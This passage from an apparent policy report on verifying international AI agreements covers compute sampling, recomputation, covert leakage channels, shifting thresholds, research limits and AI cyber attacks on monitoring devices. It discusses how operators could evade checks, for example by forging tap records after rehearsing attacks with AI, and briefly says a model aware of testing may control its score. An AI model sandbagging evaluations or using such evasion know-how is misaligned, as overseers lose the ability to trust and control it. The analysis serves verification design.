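| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

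The total amount of work doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the total is much larger than the sample, 300 checks give the same assurance for a million units as for a billion.

If more than about 1% of a data center's activity broke the rules, 300 checks would probably reveal it, but they could miss a lower rate. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, 1% of which is 170 million. Sampling works much better for some rules than for others. If the agreement bans using AI to help design a biological weapon, and 1,000 of the day's requests break the ban, 300 checks have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of finding one. A large training run is easier to catch because it takes up much more of a cluster's time.

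The chance of sampling part of a training run also depends on how the record divides work into units. On the 10,000-chip cluster, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.9% of the chip-hours available in 100 days. If each unit represents one chip-hour, 300 checks are almost certain to include part of that run. But if each unit is a whole job, and the run is one job among a million, the chance falls to 0.03%. The units should represent equal amounts of computing, or the verifier should give larger jobs a higher chance of selection.

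A sample taken after 100 days could come too late, so the verifier would do better to sample every day, which could catch both abrupt and gradual diversion. If an operator suddenly gives the whole cluster to a forbidden run, almost any check that day will find it. If the operator diverts 5% of the cluster's time, 59 checks on the first day give a 95% chance of catching it.

The arithmetic holds only if the prover can't predict which units the verifier will choose and commits to its records before learning the choice. The verifier must also detect every violation in the units it checks. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding at least one with 300 checks and a 1% violation rate falls from 95% to 78%. The most important condition is that the record includes all the work, since the verifier can't sample an entry that doesn't exist.

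The isolated facility might eventually become unnecessary if the prover could use its own machines to produce zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of requests. A zero-knowledge proof confirms the result of a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. These proofs take a lot of computing time. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rule.

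Those 100 chips are 0.05% of the 200,000-chip fleet. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, although this estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips usually work with rounded decimals, and reproducing that rounding exactly inside a proof is still an open problem.

### When honest runs don't match

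Rounding causes trouble for ordinary recomputation too, because the order of addition can change the answer. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 and 4, rounds the result to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips round much more finely, but they perform enormous numbers of additions, and the order of those additions can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many users' requests the chip processes together (the batch size). The resulting differences are usually harmless. Occasionally, though, two possible next words are almost tied, and a tiny difference changes which one the model selects. Everything it writes after that may then be different.

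An honest prover could therefore fail a check. If honest work fails to match once in 1,000 times, an audit of 300 units has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Daily audits would then produce false alarms on about 95 days a year. Accepting near matches reduces false alarms, but it gives a dishonest operator some freedom to alter the output or hide information in it.

Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding exactly. The prover records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, the way the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during normal use, so the extra record is small. He has demonstrated the approach on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using proof-of-concept software that imitates the original order of addition. He has not optimized the software for speed.

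Baker and colleagues suggest using whole numbers instead, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order. Converting a model to whole numbers is a common way to make it run more efficiently, though it doesn't help on some newer chips. The prover would also have to record the starting values of any random number generators, and the verifier would rerun whole batches if one user's request could affect the answer to another's.

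A third approach allows for small differences and tests whether they are plausible. One such method, DiFR, reprocesses the recorded answer and checks whether the declared model would have produced it, given rounding differences. This can reveal that an operator used a different model or a less precise copy of the same one. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University also presented a prototype that handles small differences.

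Training is harder to check than inference. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a verifier can pick two neighboring copies and repeat the steps between them. But a dishonest developer might fake a history that passes these spot checks. Baker and colleagues review research on three proposed defenses: requiring a random starting point, requiring a random order for the training data, and testing whether each saved copy remembers the data it has just seen. Experiments on these defenses have been limited. The data order also can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data during training, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

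Even an exact match shows only that the declared computation took place, not that it was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a long conversation helps with a cyberattack takes judgment. Cankaya would let AI systems do some of this screening inside the isolated facility. Those systems would need to resist text written to mislead them and rarely raise false alarms.

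### Work that never enters the record

Recomputation can't reveal a hidden data center. Even at a declared site, the operator could leave work out by claiming that busy chips were idle or by moving information past the taps.

Power meters make it harder to pass off busy chips as idle. In another check, called a memory challenge, the verifier fills the machines' memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machines return the right pieces quickly enough, their memory has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives hours. The chips can't do useful work in the meantime. He also knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably tell data in one server's memory from data in the server next to it.

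Information can bypass a tap as radio waves, sound or small changes on a power line. Cankaya thinks that blocking every such signal is unrealistic, but that shielding and deliberate noise could hold the leakage below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry more than 10 million characters of text a day. This defense would stop someone at the site from removing a secretly trained model, but not from sending out the results of secret research. An agreement that limits AI R&D automation would therefore have to allow far less leakage than one that limits training.

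### Designs and pilots in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 28 April 2026) gives the most detailed design for the taps. They would hash all the traffic on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. A second device, called a Secure Gateway Device, would remove signals that the hashes can't reveal, such as messages hidden in the timing of the traffic or in the technical labels attached to each packet.

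Where the equipment needs random numbers, the two sides would generate them together using a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them. Neither side can control the outcome because neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Their paper contains only a design and a cost forecast, so it doesn't show that the device would withstand an attack.

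Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the July letter from AI company employees, describes network taps and DiFR running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe memory. The announcement describes the pilot as work in progress and doesn't report how often it catches false declarations or wrongly flags honest ones, the two rates that would show how many checks a real agreement needs.

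*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the startup Lucid Computing, describes a project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute attacks Lucid's system, following a test plan that it writes and doesn't show Lucid beforehand. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

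The project has four acceptance targets. The right-hand column considers what each would contribute to an international agreement.

| Target | What success would contribute |
|---|---|
| Estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10% | A rough check on total work. On the 10,000-chip cluster, a 10% error over 100 days is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Detect an unauthorized change in the chips' location | Evidence that declared chips have stayed at their site between inspections |
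| Detect network traffic above an approved level | Warning of large unexpected transfers, but not of small ones |
| Fix every security flaw rated high or critical that the tests uncover | Protection against the attacks that the testers found |

Estimates from power use that met the target would be accurate enough to support a limit of 10^25 FLOP on that cluster, but not 10^24. Meeting the target even on 16 chips would be useful, because the testers will also try to falsify the power readings. A rival state would have little use for an estimate that is accurate only when the operator is honest.

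Unlike MIRI's design, Lucid's first version keeps measurements of network traffic but not the traffic itself, so a verifier could not go back months later and recompute a user's request. This reduces how much sensitive data is stored, but it also limits what verifiers can check later. The first version also relies partly on security features inside the processors, which Cankaya would avoid in an agreement between rivals. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately and test it in its partners' research clusters.

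The biggest gap in this field is independent attack testing. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced significantly but the work needed to deploy them had not. Amodo rated the security of the recomputing servers, the physical protection of sites and the means of confirming that taps are correctly installed as "not on track". Attack testing of recomputation had not started. Lucid hopes to complete independent testing of some of these parts within 18 months.

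Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty. Its testbed has 16 chips, and scaling up to a site with 100,000 is an unsolved problem. Lucid predicts that the hardest part will be the number of devices needed in the path of the data and the need to prove that workers have installed each one correctly.

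## Keeping limits meaningful as less computing power buys more capability

Even with perfect monitoring, a fixed compute threshold loses force, because developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP each year.

The limit in MIRI's draft treaty could weaken within a year. Scher and colleagues proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP because in August 2025 that was slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the lowest of the main estimates, a year later a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with a run of 10^24 FLOP. The ban would then permit a model that its drafters meant to exclude. They expected some erosion, and warned that models trained at the limit would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement took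 effect.

The general relationship is:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *r*^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates of *r* run from about 3 to about 60.

### Why the estimates differ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the lowest figure. It studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much of the improvement in predicting text came from better methods rather than larger models or more data. It estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, falling to roughly a third each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

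*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. The method places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Epoch AI also checked the estimate by looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less computing power.

MIRI published a much higher estimate in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and scores them on an index that averages ten common tests. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median result is a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach a given score. An average weighted by the author's judgment gives about 60-fold. The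 author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that results from this method vary too much to trust, from a yearly fall of about twofold at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had made their successors look unusually efficient. Shah withdrew that objection after the author removed both models and the weighted average was 44-fold and the median still 16-fold. He agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress, and his own forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold over the next year.

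Much of the gap between the estimates arises because MIRI's figure includes post-training and the benefit of learning from stronger models, which the threefold figure leaves out. MIRI's figure may also be inflated, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune newer models to popular tests. In some newer models, part of the computation has also moved from training to inference, when the model answers a question.

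The MIRI analysis separates catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, from progress at the frontier, which is how fast better methods improve the most capable models. For a treaty meant to stop others from reproducing a known dangerous capability, the catch-up rate matters more, and it is probably well above threefold.

Negotiators can't treat any of these figures as constant. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better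 balance between model size and training data. If this is right, an agreement that stopped training runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains, and a small hidden cluster would benefit less from those gains than the averages suggest.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces better AI systems. Governance measures that were adequate could then become insufficient very quickly, even with no new chips.

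### The shrinking cluster

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what the same capability would require after two years at three rates of progress, assuming the chips do not improve.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 29-day run | Chips for a one-year run | Time until 100 chips can do it in 29 days |
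|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 88 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 | 40 | 3 | 1.7 years |

Satellites and power records can reveal a cluster of 10,000 chips, the size needed today. Scher and colleagues consider it unclear whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000, so even at the slowest rate, the cluster needed may within two years be too small to find. At 16-fold, it would fit in a small room. A state willing to spend a year on a run would need even fewer chips, as the one-year column shows, although a longer project gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to expose it.

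Chip counts would also have to become more accurate. A 0.1% error in the count of China's chips at the end of 2025 could hide about 1,160 of them. That is about a ninth of the chips a cheater would need today, but after two years at the threefold rate it would be slightly more than enough.

More people could also afford to cheat. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips cost $300 million. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year. If efficiency also tripled every year, the same capability would cost about $18 million after two years, or about $620,000 if efficiency grew 16-fold a year.

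MIRI's draft sets a much lower threshold for registering clusters, at 16 H100s. If efficiency improved threefold a year, that threshold would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

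### Capability that a training limit misses

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Newer methods let separate sites train their own copies of the model and combine the results periodically, so the sites communicate much less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread over several clusters from training on computers that a community contributes, and warns that both could help developers arrange their computing to stay below regulatory thresholds.

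Rahman simulated training across many sites, each too small to require registration under any existing proposal. In the simulation, a developer could exceed every compute threshold that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed, but a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about three times as much as it would at one site. Costs rose steeply for larger runs, and exceeding 10^26 FLOP took nearly $4 billion of hardware.

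These results extrapolate a long way. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the experiments behind the simulation's main efficiency estimates combined at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulation also assumes that the developer can find enough high-quality data and keep the project hidden for up to two years.

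Rahman expects little from restricting internet speeds or watching traffic between sites, because a determined developer could get around both. Rahman expects tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to work better. Rahman would also amend MIRI's draft so that states register clusters by their memory as well as their speed, since memory limits the size of the model each site can train.

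Post-training and extra inference can also add capability without a larger initial training run. In reinforcement learning, one kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the index with extra inference to reason before answering, and 41 without it. A rule based on training compute would not account for this difference.

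MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training and limits it accordingly, but sets no FLOP limit on inference with permitted models. Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference would require more invasive measures, and they name the growing use of inference as a threat to their design. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model's practice attempts are themselves inference. A treaty therefore has to state whether these attempts count towards the training limit, and inspectors have to tell them apart from answers to customers.

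A third way around the limit is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's FLOP total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, so a run far below the threshold can produce some of the capability of a run far above it. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep serving powerful existing models, and anyone able to query them could collect their outputs as training data.

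Distillation may threaten a cap less than it first appears. According to another comment on the MIRI analysis, the consequences for governance are "not so dire" if cheap models depend on expensive ones. Small developers could approach the capability of existing models, but surpassing them might still take a large training run, which inspectors are more likely to find. That helps only if the models already in use are safe enough for others to copy.

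### Planning for difficult conditions

Harack and colleagues designed their verification proposals around four pessimistic assumptions: distributed training is efficient, governments use AI in secret, treaties cover those secret uses, and algorithms may improve rapidly, greatly increasing what a given amount of compute can do. They reason that a system built for these conditions should also work in easier ones. The assumption about distributed training is more pessimistic than Rahman's results, in which spreading a training run over many sites is possible but expensive. The assumption about algorithms looks sensible given the range of estimates of algorithmic progress.

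This caution would require states to install equipment at far more sites. If distributed training remains expensive, they could reasonably begin with the largest data centers and extend the checks later. Even with cautious verification, states would still have to keep the threshold up to date.

### Thresholds that move

The simplest remedy is to schedule reductions of the limit in the agreement itself. A limit of 10^25 FLOP that fell by two-thirds each year would reach 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. Developers could plan for the reductions, and governments would not have to negotiate each one.

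If the limit falls on a schedule, negotiators have to choose the rate in advance. If the limit falls threefold a year but efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the limit will be 28 times too high after two years. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be 28 times too low and will block training that poses no new danger. Negotiators also can't anticipate breakthroughs when they set the schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

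A lower limit is useful only while inspectors can enforce it. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which announces a paper on detecting hidden chips, raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point where training runs become too small to monitor. If inspectors cannot find clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips, the 29-day run in the example reaches that point after about two years at the threefold rate, or ten months at the 16-fold rate.

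A technical body could adjust the limit as evidence arrived. MIRI's draft provides for tests of models trained in the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If those models improved unusually fast, the technical body would have a reason to lower the thresholds. The body's head has a 30-day emergency power that covers the training limits, the size of cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research.

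Reviews would have to be frequent. At the 16-fold rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves every three months, so an annual review would leave the limit far out of date. The larger problem is that the United States and China could each veto a change. If a lower limit would hurt a government's companies, that government could wait 30 days for the old limit to return.

Existing treaties offer several ways to update technical rules without renegotiating the whole agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, as Scher and colleagues note. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the annexes is approved if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. Under the Montreal Protocol on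 ozone-depleting substances, members who can't reach consensus can tighten the schedule for controlled chemicals by a qualified majority, and the decision binds those who voted against it.

An AI treaty could similarly put its purpose and decision-making rules in the main text and its FLOP limits, cluster sizes and chip definitions in an annex. Majority voting would make little difference in a council of two. The chemical weapons procedure is more useful because silence counts as approval, whereas under MIRI's draft an emergency change ends unless both powers approve it. Negotiators could reverse that default, so that a lower limit stayed in force until the council agreed to raise it. Each government would then face a greater risk that the technical body would restrict its companies by mistake, and might demand more control over who runs that body.

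### Rules based on the model

A capability trigger applies when a model shows a specified ability, however much compute went into the model. Efficiency gains and distillation therefore don't weaken the rule itself. But developers would have to pause training at intervals to test the model, and inspectors would need a way to secure any copy that had the ability. The tests would also have to reveal abilities that a model or its developer might conceal. A compute threshold would still be useful for deciding which training runs to test, and it could be set well below the level at which anyone expects danger.

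A list of permitted models would make inspection simpler. Inspectors would compare the digital fingerprint of each model in a data center with the fingerprints on the list, and any model not on the list would be a violation. A new model that took a hundredth of the usual compute would be as easy to reject as one that took the full amount. But every update would need approval, which would slow harmless improvements and give the approving body great power over companies. A list also wouldn't stop an operator from using a permitted model for dangerous work, and inspectors couldn't apply it to an undeclared cluster.

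### Verifying limits on research

States could try to slow the research that produces better algorithms instead of adjusting to them after they appear. Rahman's simulation assumes that under MIRI's treaty, efficiency would improve by 50% a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the example run would still take about 4,400 chips after two years, and 100 chips would be enough only after 11 years. Rahman settled on the 50% figure after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, and nobody has tested whether a ban would work that well. But the simulation shows why the drafters think chip limits need to be combined with research limits.

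The draft restricts research into more efficient training, better chips, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. A division of the technical body would sort this work into banned research and controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. Research on specialized AI could continue as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

Each country would create or empower an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighboring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from either country, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent abuse. They could also track where former AI researchers worked, and place auditors in organizations whose permitted projects closely resembled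 banned ones.

Monitoring computing would provide another check. Inspectors would compare the code for a monitored training run with the list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think this could work partly because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could plausibly keep in touch with these companies' technical staff, but not with everyone who might have a good idea.

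*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, some of which are not ready to use. One would have an AI system read a company's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see the rest. The inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. Companies might also have to submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no banned research was under way. Testers could also look for unexplained improvements in a company's models.

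Other mechanisms are closer to existing practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, a precedent for full-time auditors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections, though none has ever done so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers identifies whistleblower protection as an easy first step because it needs no new technology.

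### Can anyone detect a forbidden idea?

Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher cites a study which found that developers created about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A few researchers looking for an entirely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

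However, an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, and researchers need more compute to find out whether it will. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that a review of past research and some small tests found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, inspectors could miss many early experiments and still catch the work needed to turn them into better frontier models. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research, so a treaty should not depend on this constraint alone.

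Legal penalties would also discourage people whom inspectors never found. Most researchers want a lawful career, and investors would avoid a prohibited field. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate probably applies more to companies and universities than to a government running its own secret project.

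Developers could get around a ban that covers only algorithms by improving their data. Epoch AI's article on software progress suggests that most of the gain may come from improved data. Scher's catalog therefore includes reviews of training data for forbidden improvements. These reviews would require closer access to a company's files, and inspectors would need a way to tell prohibited improvements from routine error correction.

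### Freedom of inquiry

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their draft would forbid conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Because the technical body could change what is banned, a project might become illegal partway through. Researchers could therefore avoid permitted subjects close to banned ones, including some that would make AI safer.

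American law has precedents for restricting dangerous knowledge, but they have been contentious. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. The United States also controlled cryptographic techniques as military goods until 1996.

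Scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, they adopted guidelines against certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. A ban on making general-purpose AI more efficient would be broader, covering much of a field, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to oppose it.

A government could also use the lists of researchers, the interviews and the workplace monitoring to control critics. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development carries a greater danger of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unmatched power. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal authority and oversight by several countries. Their argument is persuasive only if there is a serious chance of superintelligence soon. A government that considers it remote would be giving up useful research and some freedom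 for little gain in security. If it expects superintelligence soon, it has to weigh those losses against the risk that, without research limits, inspectors would eventually need to monitor computers in people's homes.

Verification would change if AI systems did most of the research. Scher points out that monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist. But the small group of people that inspectors hoped to interview would matter less, and copies of an AI researcher would be much easier to hide than a human team.

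## Whether the checks still work when AI systems reach expert performance

By late 2026, AI systems could take over a well-defended test network without human help, find weaknesses in encryption schemes that specialists had reviewed for years, and do part of the work of building their successors. Expert performance means doing a class of tasks about as well as a skilled human professional. AI reaches it in some fields before others, so it affects different checks at different times and in different ways. Skill in cyber operations threatens monitoring equipment, and skill in AI research changes what an agreement needs to limit. A model that can tell when inspectors are testing it may also be able to control its score.

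### AI attackers and monitoring equipment

The strongest public evidence on cyber operations comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier, easier simulation that contained a planted route for attackers to find. Zero Energy had stronger defenses and no such route. The OpenAI models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

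Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, about the price of six H100 chips.

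The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions against treating the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. Larger budgets or a human guiding the model might also improve the results.

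The head start matters less for verification than for an ordinary company, because a state trying to defeat monitoring equipment in its own data center already controls the building and the surrounding network. The lack of defenders matters more, because an agreement could place guards and inspectors beside the equipment. Zero Energy also consisted largely of ordinary Windows machines, which an attacker has far more ways to attack than a simple recording device. The result is a strong reason not to rely on monitoring software that runs on the operator's own servers, but only weak evidence about devices that do one simple job.

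OpenAI had already reached a similar judgment. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that on 1 September the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level of its safety framework. Seven months earlier, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level, one step below. These are the company's own ratings. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but a government might have a version that doesn't, as AISI did. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports an AISI forecast that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have comparable abilities in 2027. A monitoring device that takes three years to develop therefore has to withstand the AI attackers that exist when inspectors install it and for as long as it stays in use.

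### Small devices, isolation and guards

Cankaya assumes that both states will use AI in their cyberattacks, and tries to leave attackers as little to attack as possible. A system's "trusted computing base" consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system to stay secure. On an ordinary server this includes the operating system and much of the networking software, and one flaw may let an attacker in. A network tap that only computes and sends hashes doesn't need most of that software, and Cankaya would build taps from circuits that run no software.

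Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a flaw. An attacker who takes control of a computer in Cankaya's isolated facility still has to get the information out of the building.

Physical inspection is meant to catch tampering with equipment. Guards and cameras would continuously monitor who enters a data center, which devices they touch and how the cables run. Inspectors would examine random samples of the simpler parts. An AI system attacking through a network can't unplug a cable or replace a sealed box. Someone in the building would have to do that, and guards could see them.

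These defenses don't have to stop every attack. Cankaya describes a state that wants to cheat undetected as a "covert adversary", a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A high enough chance of detection deters such a state, as in the example of the two rivals. If it switched off a tap, the verifier would notice the missing hashes, so it has to make the tap keep producing believable ones. If each day of forgery carries a 5% chance of discovery, a state that forges records throughout the 29-day training run in the earlier examples has a 77% chance of getting caught.

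A state could reduce its chance of getting caught by building a replica of the monitoring system, letting AI systems attack it thousands of times in secret, and using only an attack that works reliably. If this rehearsal cuts the daily risk of discovery to 0.1%, the chance over 29 days falls to about 3%.

Using several devices with different designs makes an attack harder to rehearse. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of finding a reliable attack on any one design. If three designs have nothing in common, its chance of finding attacks on all three is 2.7%. But if all three contain the same flawed component, the chance could be close to 30%. Separate supply chains and published attack tests therefore matter as much as the number of devices.

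A covert attacker could also pass off a failed attempt as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes that engineers test the equipment long enough to learn its usual faults, and that the parties agree on an investigation that attributes each anomaly to error or malice. He calls his threat analysis underdeveloped and asks security experts to correct it. Until they have attacked a working system, the case for small devices rests mainly on sound design principles.

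### What AI has found in cryptography

A tap also depends on the mathematics behind its hashes and signatures, and AI has begun to find weaknesses there too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

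The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme. Claude also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack would require encrypted versions of 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could obtain.

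On 30 November, Anthropic released a more surprising result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two American standards for resisting quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of independent cryptographers, explains that the new quantum attack has a running time of

n^O(log n)

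for a fixed number of structured components, each of size n. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. The two standards use n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64. But the O in the formula hides a constant that makes the real exponent far larger. The group estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The older attacks are cheaper, and they are already beyond practical reach.

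The group expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and none on "unstructured" lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Separate work has produced slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. It uses OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. As of October, researchers had not independently verified the disproof, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

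CNA reports that on 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that the recent discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more worried about the future, and describes "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

For an AI agreement, the consequences depend on what the cryptography does:

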